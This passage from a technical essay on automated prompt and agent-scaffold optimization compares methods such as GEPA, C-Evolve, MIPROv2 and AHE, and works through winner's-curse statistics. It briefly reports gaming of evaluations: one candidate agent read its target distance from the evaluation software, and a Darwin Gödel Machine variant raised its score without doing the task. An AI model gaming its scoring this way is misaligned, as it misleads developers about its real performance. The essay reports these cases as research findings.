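| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
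| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every benchmark with both models. It beat GRPO on five of six, using 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark, while GRPO used 24,000. The results on the two search-based benchmarks and PUPA are the most convincing. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so GEPA's 10-point gain with GPT-4.1 mini amounts to three problems, and GRPO's 6-point lead over GEPA with Qwen amounts to about two.

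Some of GEPA's gains transferred from one model to another. Prompts it evolved on Qwen raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points without further changes, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

GEPA also has an optional crossover step, Merge, which combines modules from lineages that have improved different parts of the system. Merge raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 65.2% to 66.4% but lowered Qwen's from 54.9% to 52.4%, mostly because of a 10-point drop on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues think GEPA merged at the wrong times for Qwen, since merging should help most after the lineages have diverged.

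### Deploying a group of prompts

GEPA keeps specialists as parents but returns one prompt, so a skill that only a specialist has is lost unless a descendant of the winner acquires it. C-Evolve returns one prompt from each of its three islands and combines their answers. It takes the majority answer when answers can be compared directly, as in mathematics. For open-ended tasks, a language model picks the most representative answer.

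The best specialists don't necessarily make a good voting group. In the table of four candidates, A, C and D together cover all five tasks, but task 3 is the only one that two of them solve. On each of the others, one answer is right and two are wrong, so a majority vote is certain to get only task 3 right, while A alone solves three tasks. A voting group needs prompts that are usually right on the same tasks and make different mistakes.

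C-Evolve therefore changes its fitness score partway through the search. In the first stage, each prompt's fitness is its own score. In the second, the program forms ten groups per round by taking one prompt from each island at random. A prompt's voting score $v$ is the average score of the groups it took part in, and the program updates its fitness $s$ by

$$s \leftarrow 0.8\,s + 0.2\,v.$$

The program then deletes the prompt with the lowest fitness on each island. With ten prompts per island and ten groups, a prompt is in only one group per round on average, so a single voting score depends heavily on the other prompts in that group. Averaging over rounds reduces this effect. The program also stores each prompt's answers, so it can take majority votes for new groups without running the prompts again.

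Li and colleagues' best evidence for the voting score comes from IFBench with Qwen3 8B. In their reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, which selects prompts by their individual scores, the best prompts from three islands scored 41.2%, 36.7% and 37.1%, and their combined answers scored 41.2%. C-Evolve's three prompts scored 40.5%, 39.8% and 38.8%, but their combined answers scored 43.9%.

Their comparison with GEPA is less reliable. On the three benchmarks where both have scores, C-Evolve averaged 55.0% to GEPA's 47.7% with Qwen, and 56.8% to 51.3% with GPT-4.1 mini. But Li and colleagues took GEPA's prompts from its paper instead of rerunning the search, and GEPA's HoVer prompts for GPT-4.1 mini scored 39.0% in their set-up, compared with 51.7% in the original paper. C-Evolve also runs three prompts on every question. Running them in parallel kept the time per question on a science benchmark to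 0.79 seconds, compared with 0.68 for one prompt, but the developer still pays for three sets of calls. A fairer test would give GEPA's single prompt three attempts per question and combine the answers.

### MIPROv2 and a pool fixed in advance

MIPROv2 doesn't add to its pool of instructions during the search. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced the method as MIPRO. The optimizer first runs the unoptimized system on training tasks and saves successful runs as possible worked examples. A language model then writes several instructions for each module, using summaries of the data and the system along with some of these examples. The search then chooses only among these instructions and examples.

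There can still be many combinations. Two modules with ten instructions and ten sets of examples each need only 40 texts but allow 10,000 combinations. MIPRO searches them with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to decide what to try next. The model favors choices that are common in successful combinations and rare in others, so each test provides information about every combination that shares parts with the one tested. Each test uses a random minibatch of training examples. Every few steps, MIPRO takes the combination with the best average score and tests it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the best of the fully tested combinations.

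The main weakness, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge, is that the search can't use its results to improve the instructions. If all ten instructions miss the same point, the search can only pick the best of them. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues found that MIPROv2 without worked examples stayed at the starting score of 38.0%, while GEPA, which also changes only instructions, reached 69.0%. Many of the lessons in GEPA's long search prompt would have been hard to guess before seeing the failures.

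### More candidates or better measurements

GEPA never deletes anything, so its budget limits the size of the pool, and most of the budget goes on the full selection set. If the set has $n$ tasks, scoring the starting program costs $n$ rollouts, and each child that enters the pool costs $n + 6$ with minibatches of three. With a budget of $B$ rollouts, the pool can therefore reach about

$$K \approx 1 + \frac{B - n}{n + 6}$$

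candidates if every child passes the gate. For 2,250 rollouts, this gives 103 candidates with 16 selection tasks, 32 with 64 and 9 with 256.

Hu and Tang measured almost the same numbers. They ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B on TREC (sorting questions by the kind of answer they need) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages by purpose), and compared the runs at 2,250 metric calls (rollouts). The error column is the standard error of a single candidate's score if it solves 60% of all tasks. The last two columns give the real gain, in percentage points, on 600 held-out questions.

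| Selection tasks | Programs in the pool | Standard error of one score | Held-out gain, TREC | Held-out gain, Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91 | 12 points | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| 64 | 32 | 6 points | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 9 | 3 points | 19.0 | 0.8 |

With 16 selection tasks, GEPA wrote about 107 new prompts on average to get its 91 programs, so the minibatch gate rejected few of the prompts.

For a fixed budget, more candidates mean a less accurate score for each. Since $K$ times $n$ is roughly constant, the error grows with the square root of the number of candidates, and ten times as many candidates make each score about three times as uncertain. The benefit of a larger pool also grows slowly. Under a model that Hu and Tang use, the candidate with the highest score is truly better than the average candidate by an expected

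$$\kappa_K \, \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, $e$ is the standard error of each score, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.

Suppose the budget is 1,024 rollouts, candidates solve around 60% of tasks, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points. Picking the top scorer from 4 candidates tested on 256 tasks each gives an expected advantage of 4.4 points over the average candidate. The advantage rises to 5.6 points with 16 candidates on 64 tasks each, then falls back to 4.4 with 64 candidates on 16 tasks each. If the standard deviation were 10 points, 64 candidates would do nearly as well as 16, because larger differences are easier to detect. GEPA's candidates are related and improve over time, so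 these figures don't apply to it directly, but it involves the same tradeoff between trying more candidates and measuring each one accurately.

In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs, neither effect clearly outweighed the other. The differences in held-out gain between 16 and 256 selection tasks could have been due to chance, although the 16-task set greatly inflated the winning candidate's selection score. On TREC, most of the extra search was unnecessary. With 256 selection tasks, GEPA had found three candidates and gained 18.9 points after only 1,000 rollouts.

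MIPROv2 allows a cleaner test of the effect of measurement accuracy, because its pool stays the same size when the selection set grows. Hu and Tang gave it 16 instructions and 24 trials, each on the full selection set. On TREC, its held-out gain was 5.8 points with 16 selection tasks and 11.4 with 256, and the larger set did better in all five pairs of runs. On Banking77, the returned prompt was 1.6 points worse than the original when selected on 16 tasks and 0.1 points better when selected on 256. The larger set required 6,144 rollouts per run instead of 384.

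## Why large candidate pools are hard to understand

With the same budget, GEPA could end with 9 programs or with 91. Either way, a developer who wants to deploy the highest-scoring program has to work out why it scores higher than the one she started with, and whether the reason will hold on other tasks. The program's text may not show why, and some of the edits it inherited from earlier candidates may do nothing. Its average score doesn't show which tasks earlier versions solved but it fails. The search also leaves more candidates and records of runs than anyone can read.

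Researchers have measured how much inherited edits contribute and the losses on individual tasks. But the claims that winning texts are puzzling and that there is too much to read are based on examples and arithmetic.

### A prompt that gives no reason

Promptbreeder's best prompt for GSM8K was "SOLUTION", which Fernando and colleagues call "unintuitively simple". Reading the prompt does not reveal why it won. One possible explanation, made in hindsight, is that PaLM 2-L continued whatever text it was given, and in textbooks the heading "Solution" usually comes before a worked answer. But the same explanation would apply equally to "ANSWER" or "WORKING", and it gives no reason to expect "SOLUTION" to beat "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Testing it would require running similar headings on the same questions. Without such a test, the score shows only that the prompt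 works on one model and one benchmark.

Longer prompts can be just as puzzling. Another prompt that Promptbreeder evolved for GSM8K resembles a teacher's rules for presenting homework. It has items numbered III to V but no I or II, and it asks for the answer "in full sentences and in words", although the original problem description asked for a numeral. A reader can't tell which of these lines help and which have no effect.

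Later optimizers usually produce text that is easier to interpret. GEPA's page of advice on Wikipedia searches describes a specific mistake and how to avoid it, so a developer can see what the advice is for but may still not know whether it helps. Researchers could measure how hard this is to judge by asking people to predict, from the text alone, which of two candidates scores higher.

### Crediting eight edits

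Suppose a scaffold search accepts eight edits one after another, and the final agent scores six points higher than the original. If the edits contributed equally, each added 0.75 points. Suppose also that an unchanged agent's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, where one run is one attempt at every task. That figure is realistic, since *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.8 points across twenty agents, and *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu et al., 2026) found a typical value of 2.3 for a travel-planning agent.

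To detect a true difference of $\delta$ points between two versions 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about

$$m \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each version, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one run. For the whole gain of six points, four runs of each are enough. For a single edit worth 0.75 points, she needs 251, because an effect one eighth the size takes 64 times as many runs. Testing the original and all eight later versions would take 2,259 runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues paid about $0.77 per attempt to run a small coding agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. At that price, the 2,259 runs would cost about $155,000, while their searches on that agent cost between $723 and $1,629.

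A developer who can switch each edit on and off independently needs fewer runs. She can run all 256 combinations twice. Each edit is on in half of the 512 runs and off in the other half, so every run contributes to all eight estimates. This gives each edit's average effect with about the same precision in less than a quarter of the runs. But later edits often depend on earlier ones. If edit 6 repairs a tool that edit 2 added, it does nothing without edit 2.

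The edits probably won't contribute equally. If one edit added all six points, the developer could usually identify it with four runs per version. The other seven could still raise or lower the score by a point or two without the developer noticing.

Tian and colleagues found accepted edits that did nothing. In a 13-round search with the small model Qwen3.5-4B, one accepted edit switched on a self-check whose instructions were in a file that did not exist. The search's acceptance rule allowed small drops in the score, so an edit with no effect could pass. Another accepted edit silently removed a limit on repeated identical calls. A second search, on web tasks, accepted three more edits that never ran. Tian and colleagues now require evidence that an edit's code ran at least once before they judge it, which takes far less compute than hundreds of repeated runs.

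### What component studies found

*Beneath the Surface* tests parts of evolved agents directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran four search methods with GPT-5.4 on two agents and two benchmarks, which gave sixteen winners, one for each combination. The methods were GEPA, Hyperagents, A-Evolve and AHE. AHE, which Lin, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), searches over a coding agent's files. The search could edit the source code of one agent, MiniSWE, but only the prompts, settings and surrounding code of the other, OpenAI's Codex. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of 97 customer-service tasks at a bank.

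In eight of the winners, they identified two groups of changes with different functions. They added each group alone to the original agent, along with any code it needed, and ran every version eight times. The table gives the change in average success rate, in percentage points. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task.

| Benchmark | Agent and search | First part alone | Second part alone | Complete winner |
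|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | MiniSWE, AHE | Display of tool output: +0.8 | Instructions: +4.7 | +5.4 |
| Banking | MiniSWE, Hyperagents | Direct access to the bank's tools: +7.0 | Instructions: +4.6 | +5.2 |
| Banking | Codex, AHE | Guidance inserted by code: −0.7 | Prompt and skills: +4.5 | +5.9 |
| Banking | Codex, Hyperagents | Guidance inserted by code: +6.9 | Skills: +6.2 | +6.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniSWE, AHE | Instructions: +1.8 | Checks before submission: +3.2 | +4.4 |
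| Terminal-Bench 2 | MiniSWE, GEPA | Task guidance: +1.4 | Choice of command shell: −1.9 | +2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex, AHE | Prompt and skills: +0.3 | Storage of context and skills: 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Codex, Hyperagents | Instructions: −0.8 | Installing software at the start: −1.9 | +2.7 |

On the banking tasks, one part alone produced at least three quarters of each winner's gain. In the two Hyperagents winners, either part alone produced most or all of the gain. Removing the instructions from the MiniSWE winner would raise its score from 32.6% to 34.4%, and removing the tool access instead would lower it only to 32.0%. Removing both would return it to 27.4%, so a developer who tested each removal separately could wrongly conclude that neither part matters. In such a case, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the two parts. Wang, Wang and colleagues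 estimate that the combined gain was 6.3 points less than the sum of the separate gains, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 11.7.

The results on Terminal-Bench 2 are harder to interpret. With eight runs per version and a standard deviation of 3 points, a difference of less than 3 points could easily be chance, and most of the differences are that small. The gains from the two parts also add up to less than the complete winner's gain, so other changes may account for the rest.

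The same study compared the parts with a generic reminder to check the tools and verify the result. Fifteen of the sixteen parts did better than the reminder. The reminder raised the score by at most 0.4 points and in one case lowered it by 4.2 points, so adding just any advice would not have produced the gains.

Other studies also found that a few edits produced most of the gain. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied MapGPT, an agent that follows directions through simulated buildings. One search raised its success on held-out tasks by 6.6 points with three edits. When the researchers added the edits one at a time, a tolerance for small errors in elevation raised success by 5.2 points, new decision rules lowered it by 0.2, and tags in the agent's history lowered it by 3.6. A different search found its own version of the elevation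 edit, which accounted for that search's whole gain. Neither search identified which edit mattered, although both had detailed logs.

Tian and colleagues removed parts from their winning agent instead. On held-out tasks, the Qwen3.5-4B agent lost 9 points without its three new tools and 12 without its file of lessons from earlier runs. Removing two pieces of control code, or three rewritten prompts and settings, made no measurable difference. Because they ran most versions only twice, those parts could still have added a few points.

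In Lin and colleagues' own test of AHE on Terminal-Bench 2, long-term memory alone added 5.6 points, tools alone added 3.3, and middleware (code that runs around the model's calls) alone added 2.2. The new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3 points, while the complete agent gained 7.3. At a standard deviation of 3 points, they would need nearly 30 runs per version to establish an effect as small as the middleware's or the system prompt's. The prompt contains 79 lines of general working rules that, they say, rely on the other components. That would explain why the prompt lowered the score when added alone, but it also means that this test can't show whether the prompt helps the complete agent.

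*Asclepius* (2026), a study of clinical agents, measured how much an evolved operating manual added when the other components were already present. The improvement was 0.12 on an overall score of about 4 and 0.02 on held-out cases, and either difference could be due to chance. Zhang, Dai and colleagues examined what DarwinX had added to Monet for Terminal-Bench and found seven new skills, all for checking work before finishing. They call this an exploratory attribution because the search selected the skills together and they did not test each one separately.

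Researchers can also divide a gain by cause instead of by edit. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes running the original scaffold with the winner's computing budget to see how much of the gain comes from extra computation. The next step is to disable any shortcuts found in the winner and measure how far the score falls.

### Tasks won and lost behind one average

Each of the sixteen winners in *Beneath the Surface* solved some tasks that the original agent had failed in all eight attempts, and failed every attempt at some tasks that the original had solved. When Hyperagents evolved a MiniSWE agent for banking, the agent's average rose by 5.2 points. It gained 13 tasks but lost 10, so a bank that depended on those 10 might prefer the old agent.

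Some of this turnover is luck. An unchanged agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the researchers ran that agent for two sets of eight attempts, about a quarter of the time it would solve the task in the first set but not the second, and the task would count as lost. They could estimate the share due to luck by running the original agent for another eight attempts and counting the tasks it gained and lost between the two sets.

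Records of individual runs make some score changes more convincing by showing what the agent did. The Codex agent that GEPA evolved for Terminal-Bench 2 went from 0 to 7 successes out of 8 on recovering a damaged database, because it now copied the log file before inspecting it. On an image-rendering task, it fell from 6 successes to 1. In the failed run that the researchers inspected, the agent had submitted a program that depended on a file missing from the test environment. Neither change could be inferred from the agent's average score, which fell by 1.8 points.

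Averages over groups of tasks can also hide a useful component. On the 30 hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, Lin and colleagues' complete agent scored 53.3% and the original scored 51.7%, but the original with only the new memory added scored 63.3%. They think several components each made the agent recheck its work, which used up turns on long tasks. The search had optimized the overall average, which depended most on the 55 medium tasks.

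The average may also be a poor guide to which candidate to develop further. Wang, Wang and colleagues took four groups of four winners and produced three children from each winner by the same procedure. In every group, the parent whose children improved most was not the highest scorer. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they measured improvement from the parent's own noisy score, so a lucky score makes a parent's children appear to improve less.

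### More records than anyone can read

A Promptbreeder run with 1,000 evaluations produces 100,000 worked answers. Reading them at a minute each would take about 42 40-hour weeks. Wang, Wang and colleagues had 14,880 runs of their original and evolved agents. With the help of an AI agent, they closely compared 22 pairs of runs, about 0.3% of the total. They chose tasks with the largest changes, which is a good way to find explanations but not to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

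Language models can do more of the reading, though they don't read everything either. In AHE, one model writes a report on each task and an overview of all the reports, and the model that edits the agent can check these against the original records. A revised version of A-Evolve limits each record to 12,000 characters and gives the editing model at most 30,000 characters on the banking tasks. There are 50 tasks, but that limit leaves room for only two or three records of the maximum length.

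Access to the logs doesn't ensure that a model will use them well. Zhou, Lin and colleagues deliberately removed part of the logs from three searches on a robot-arm agent. The model reported the gap in only one search, and late. In another search, the best-scoring candidate read the distance to its destination directly from the evaluation software, which it could not do in real use. Judged by its score alone, the candidate looked like progress, but the researchers excluded it.

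These cases show that people and models miss things in the records, but not how understanding declines as a pool grows. Measuring that would require comparing how well reviewers explain winners from small and large pools.

### What readable text and lineage records make possible

Prompts and code are still much easier to investigate than a model's weights. A developer can compare two versions line by line, or delete a paragraph and test the result, but she can't delete a rule from a model's billions of weights in the same way. The component studies were possible only because the researchers could separate the parts. The developer also doesn't need to understand the whole pool, since the winner's lineage contains every edit it inherited. Researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's lineage records to find a variant that had raised its score without doing the intended task.

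AHE keeps unusually complete records. It stores seven kinds of component, including prompts, tools, middleware and memory, in separate files. Each edit is one commit in Git, a version-control system, so the program can show exactly what changed and undo it. For each edit, the editing model records the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the fix, and which tasks the fix should solve or might break. After the next round, the program compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that failed. The editing model can't change the evaluation code or the records of runs.

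Lin and colleagues checked the predictions over nine rounds. Of the tasks the model predicted it would fix, 33.7% improved, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted 51.4% of all the improvements, compared with 10.6% for random guesses, but only 11.1% of the tasks that got worse, compared with 5.4%. The model's reasons are therefore useful hypotheses, but a developer can't rely on its list of risks.

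The comparison after each round is noisy too. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time and gets two attempts per round. Even if nothing changes, it will do better in the second round 31% of the time, so the program could credit an edit that had no effect. Complete records make it possible to find such an edit later and retest it, but they don't reduce the number of runs needed.

Some evidence suggests that studying records of past searches improves later ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues built EvoAudit, a tool that analyses archived searches and proposes changes to the search rules, and applied four of its proposals to A-Evolve. Across four combinations of agent and benchmark, the original A-Evolve changed the agents' scores by between −2.2 and +2.1 points, while the revised version raised them by 3.5 to 7.9 points. Both versions ran only once per combination, and the revisions drew on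 findings from the same two benchmarks, so the test doesn't show that the revisions would help elsewhere.

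## Why the winning score is too high

A developer who can't tell from a winning scaffold's text why it won has to rely on its score. That score is usually higher than the scaffold's true accuracy, even if the scoring program makes no mistakes. Each candidate's score is an unbiased estimate, meaning it would average out to the candidate's true accuracy over many sets of questions. But a candidate that gets lucky on the questions is more likely to finish first, so picking the highest score introduces an upward bias called the winner's curse.

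### Fifty equally good scaffolds

Suppose a search produces 50 scaffolds that each solve 30% of all tasks, so none is better than the others. The program tests each one on its own 100 randomly drawn questions. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 percentage points. A single scaffold has only about a 2% chance of scoring 40% or more. With 50 scaffolds, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%.

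The winner's average score follows from the distribution of the largest of many draws. Each score is roughly normal, so its error is 4.6 points times a standard normal draw. The largest of $K$ independent draws is below $z$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability for one draw. The mean of this distribution is $\kappa_K$, the expected maximum that also appeared in the comparison of pool sizes. For 50 draws it is about 2.25, so the winner's expected score is

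$$30 + 2.25 \times 4.6 \approx 40.3.$$

The winner therefore appears about 10 points better than it is. On new questions, its expected score is 30% again.

| Candidates | Expected maximum $\kappa_K$ | Winner's excess with 100 questions each | Winner's excess with 400 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
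| 50 | 2.25 | 10.3 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.9 points | 7.4 points |

Most of the bias appears with the first few candidates. Increasing the pool from 50 to 1,000 candidates adds less bias than increasing it from 1 to 5. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the bias at any pool size.

The normal approximation works well for 100 questions and 30% accuracy, but it can exaggerate the bias when there are few questions or when scores are close to 100%. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, checked it by resampling the test results of language-model configurations and small classifiers. With 16 questions in total, the actual bias was typically 60% of the predicted bias, and with 1,024 it was 96%. For three pools in which every classifier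 was more than 95% accurate, the approximation predicted a bias of nearly 8 points when each classifier had a separate set of eight questions. The actual bias was just over 2 points, because a score can't exceed 100%.

### When some scaffolds really are better

Now suppose the true accuracies vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variances of true quality and of luck add up, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of

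$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4.6^2} \approx 5.5 \text{ points}.$$

The best of 50 scaffolds measures, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean score of 30%. One standard deviation is about 5.5 points, so the winner's lead is about 12.3 points. True quality accounts for 30% of the variance in measured scores (9 of 30), so only about 3.7 points of that lead are real. On average, the winner scores 42.3% in the search but would solve only 33.7% of all tasks.

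The real share is so small because a scaffold that scores 42% is far more likely to be 34% accurate and have had good luck than to be truly 42% accurate and have had average luck. Scaffolds near 34% are common, while a true accuracy of 42% is four standard deviations above the mean.

Picking the top scorer still helps. The truly best of the 50 scaffolds is on average 6.7 points better than the mean, and picking the top scorer gains a little over half of that.

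Animal breeders have long used the same calculation. If a breeder keeps the cows with the highest milk yields, their daughters exceed the herd's average by less than the mothers did, because part of the mothers' advantage came from feed, weather and other things that daughters don't inherit. The breeder's equation is

$$R = h^2 S,$$

where $S$ is the lead of the selected parents over the herd, $h^2$ is the heritable share of the variance, and $R$ is the lead of their offspring. For the 50 scaffolds, $S$ is 12.3 points, $h^2$ is 0.30 and $R$ is 3.7 points. The developer simply retests the same scaffold instead of breeding from it.

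Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *The Optimizer's Curse* shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In 1984, Harrison and March had already written about such surprises after decisions. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, much as the 12.3-point lead shrinks to 3.7.

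One of their examples has three options whose estimates each have a standard error of 1. If all three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls as the options move apart, because the best one can then win without a lucky estimate. A simulation error in the original paper, corrected in Smith and Winkler (2007), made this fall look too fast. With gaps of 1 between the true values, the disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. It almost disappears, at 0.07, only when the gaps reach 3. Differences between scaffolds are often smaller than the standard error of their scores, so most searches are at the end of this range where the disappointment is largest.

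### Why repeating the same questions isn't enough

The 4.6-point standard error combines the prediction noise in the model's answers with the data noise from the choice of questions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, keep these apart by giving each question its own average score, around which individual attempts vary. If a scaffold solves question $x$ with probability $p_x$, and the program makes $m$ attempts at each of $n$ questions, the variance of its score is

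$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]}{m}\right].$$

Only the second term, the prediction noise, shrinks with more attempts. Suppose each of the 50 scaffolds solves 40% of the questions three times out of four and never solves the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 30%.

| Test for each scaffold | Standard error | Winner's excess among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one attempt each | 4.6 points | 10.3 points |
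| 100 questions, five attempts each | 3.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 100 questions, unlimited attempts | 3.7 points | 8.3 points |
| 500 questions, one attempt each | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |

Trying each of 100 questions five times takes as many attempts as trying 500 questions once, but here it removes far less of the bias in the winning score. Repeats would help more if a scaffold's answers varied more from one attempt to the next.

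Giving all the scaffolds the same questions doesn't solve this, because the questions may still suit one scaffold particularly well. Running more attempts on each question makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove that advantage. Even unlimited attempts would only identify the scaffold that is best on those 100 questions, which may not be the best in general.

### A model of rewrites competing with an incumbent

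Many searches accept a new candidate only if it beats the incumbent on the same questions. Hu and Tang model one round of such a search, in which $K$ rewrites compete. The measured gain of rewrite $k$ over the incumbent is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + u + \eta_k.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the real gain of rewrite $k$. Real gains vary across rewrites with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. All the rewrites have the same shared error $u$, because the program subtracts the same incumbent's score from each of theirs. If the incumbent was unlucky on these questions, every rewrite looks better than it is. The individual error $\eta_k$ is the luck of rewrite $k$ alone and has standard deviation $e_\eta$. The model treats $\Delta_k$, $u$ and $\eta_k$ as normal and independent.

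The measured gain depends only on the questions where a rewrite and the incumbent score differently. In Hu and Tang's runs, the variance from these questions implies a standard error of roughly 2 to 6 points for a gain measured on 64 questions.

The shared error can't change which rewrite comes first, so the ranking depends only on real differences and individual luck. The reliability ratio is the share of real differences in the variation between rewrites:

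$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e_\eta^2}.$$

The winner's measured gain exceeds its real gain by an average of

$$(1 - h^2)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2 + e_\eta^2} + \mathbb{E}[u].$$

The last term is zero on a fresh set of questions. For the 50 scaffolds, the formula gives 0.7 × 2.25 × 5.5, or about 8.6 points, the difference between 12.3 and 3.7. With no shared error, the real part of the winner's lead follows the breeder's equation.

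This formula describes the highest-scoring rewrite of every round, whether or not it beats the incumbent. But the developer sees gains only from the rewrites that the program accepts, and accepting only those selects for luck a second time.

Suppose the program tests only one rewrite, which is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent, and the measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. The program accepts the rewrite only if luck adds more than 5 points, which happens 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that luck in those cases averages 1.53 standard errors, or 7.6 points, so the accepted rewrite appears 2.6 points better than the incumbent on average. A rewrite that is truly 5 points better passes 84% of the time, and luck adds an average of only 1.4 points when it does. Accepted gains are most exaggerated when most proposals are harmful, because harmful rewrites, unlike most good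 ones, need luck to pass.

Both kinds of selection normally operate together. Suppose each round produces four rewrites whose true effects average −5 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the shared and individual errors in their scores each have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Averaged over all rounds, the highest-scoring rewrite's measured gain is 2.7 points too high. The program accepts a rewrite in just under half of the rounds. By a normal approximation, these accepted rewrites appear to gain almost 4 points but actually lose about 2, an overstatement of about 6 points.

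A greedy search accepts any rewrite with a positive measured gain. Hu and Tang show that if all the rewrites make the prompt slightly worse by the same amount, this search gets steadily worse on fresh questions while its log shows an improvement at every accepted step. With the same errors as before and rewrites that each lower the true score by 2 points, a search with four rewrites per round accepts one about 65% of the time and loses an average of 1.3 points per round. With 16 per round, it accepts one about 85% of the time and loses about 1.7 points, because the largest error in a rewrite's favor tends to be larger among 16 rewrites than among four.

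### What happens when the questions stay the same

In the model, every round uses fresh questions, but most searches reuse one selection set, so the luck in an accepted candidate's score carries over to the next round. A candidate's inflation is its selection score minus its held-out score. The search overstates each gain by the new incumbent's inflation minus the old one's. If the first accepted rewrite overstates its gain by 8 points and the second by 3, the second rewrite's score is 11 points more inflated than the starting prompt's.

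The second rewrite can keep so much of the first one's luck because it revises the first, so it probably gives the same answers to most of the questions, including those the first got right by chance. If the proposing model reads failures from the selection set, it can also write advice that fits those particular questions. GEPA prevents this by taking its failures from a separate feedback set, but it still selects on the same tasks throughout. In Hu and Tang's greedy runs with 16 selection questions, the incumbent's average inflation, relative to the starting prompt's, grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20.

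A lucky incumbent is also harder to beat. Suppose it solves 60% of all tasks but scores 68% on the selection set. A rewrite that solves 64% of all tasks and has none of this luck would score 64% on average, so the program would usually reject a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. But if the rewrite inherits all of the incumbent's luck, it scores 72% and passes easily. The strength of lock-in therefore depends on how much luck the rewrite inherits, which the model doesn't determine. Lock-in might be useful when most rewrites are harmful, because the incumbent's inflated score works like a stricter acceptance rule.

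The evidence is consistent with some lock-in. With 16 questions, rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh questions predicts 9.7. But Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause, and they can't tell whether the search was missing real improvements. Some late rewrites seemed slightly better on the held-out questions, though the differences could be due to chance.

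### How fast the bias can grow

A simple argument limits the bias for any number of candidates $K$. Let $X_k$ be the error in candidate $k$'s score, with standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ on $n$ questions, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result on a single question. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\max X_k}\right] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tX_k}\right] = K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2n}.$$

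The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest of $K$ positive numbers with their sum, and the last uses the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and choosing the best value of $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max X_k] \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n}}.$$

For 50 scaffolds with 30% accuracy, each tested on 100 questions, the bound is 12.8 points, compared with the actual 10.3. For 5,000 scaffolds it is only 18.9, because the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of scaffolds. The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, so it also holds for closely related candidates.

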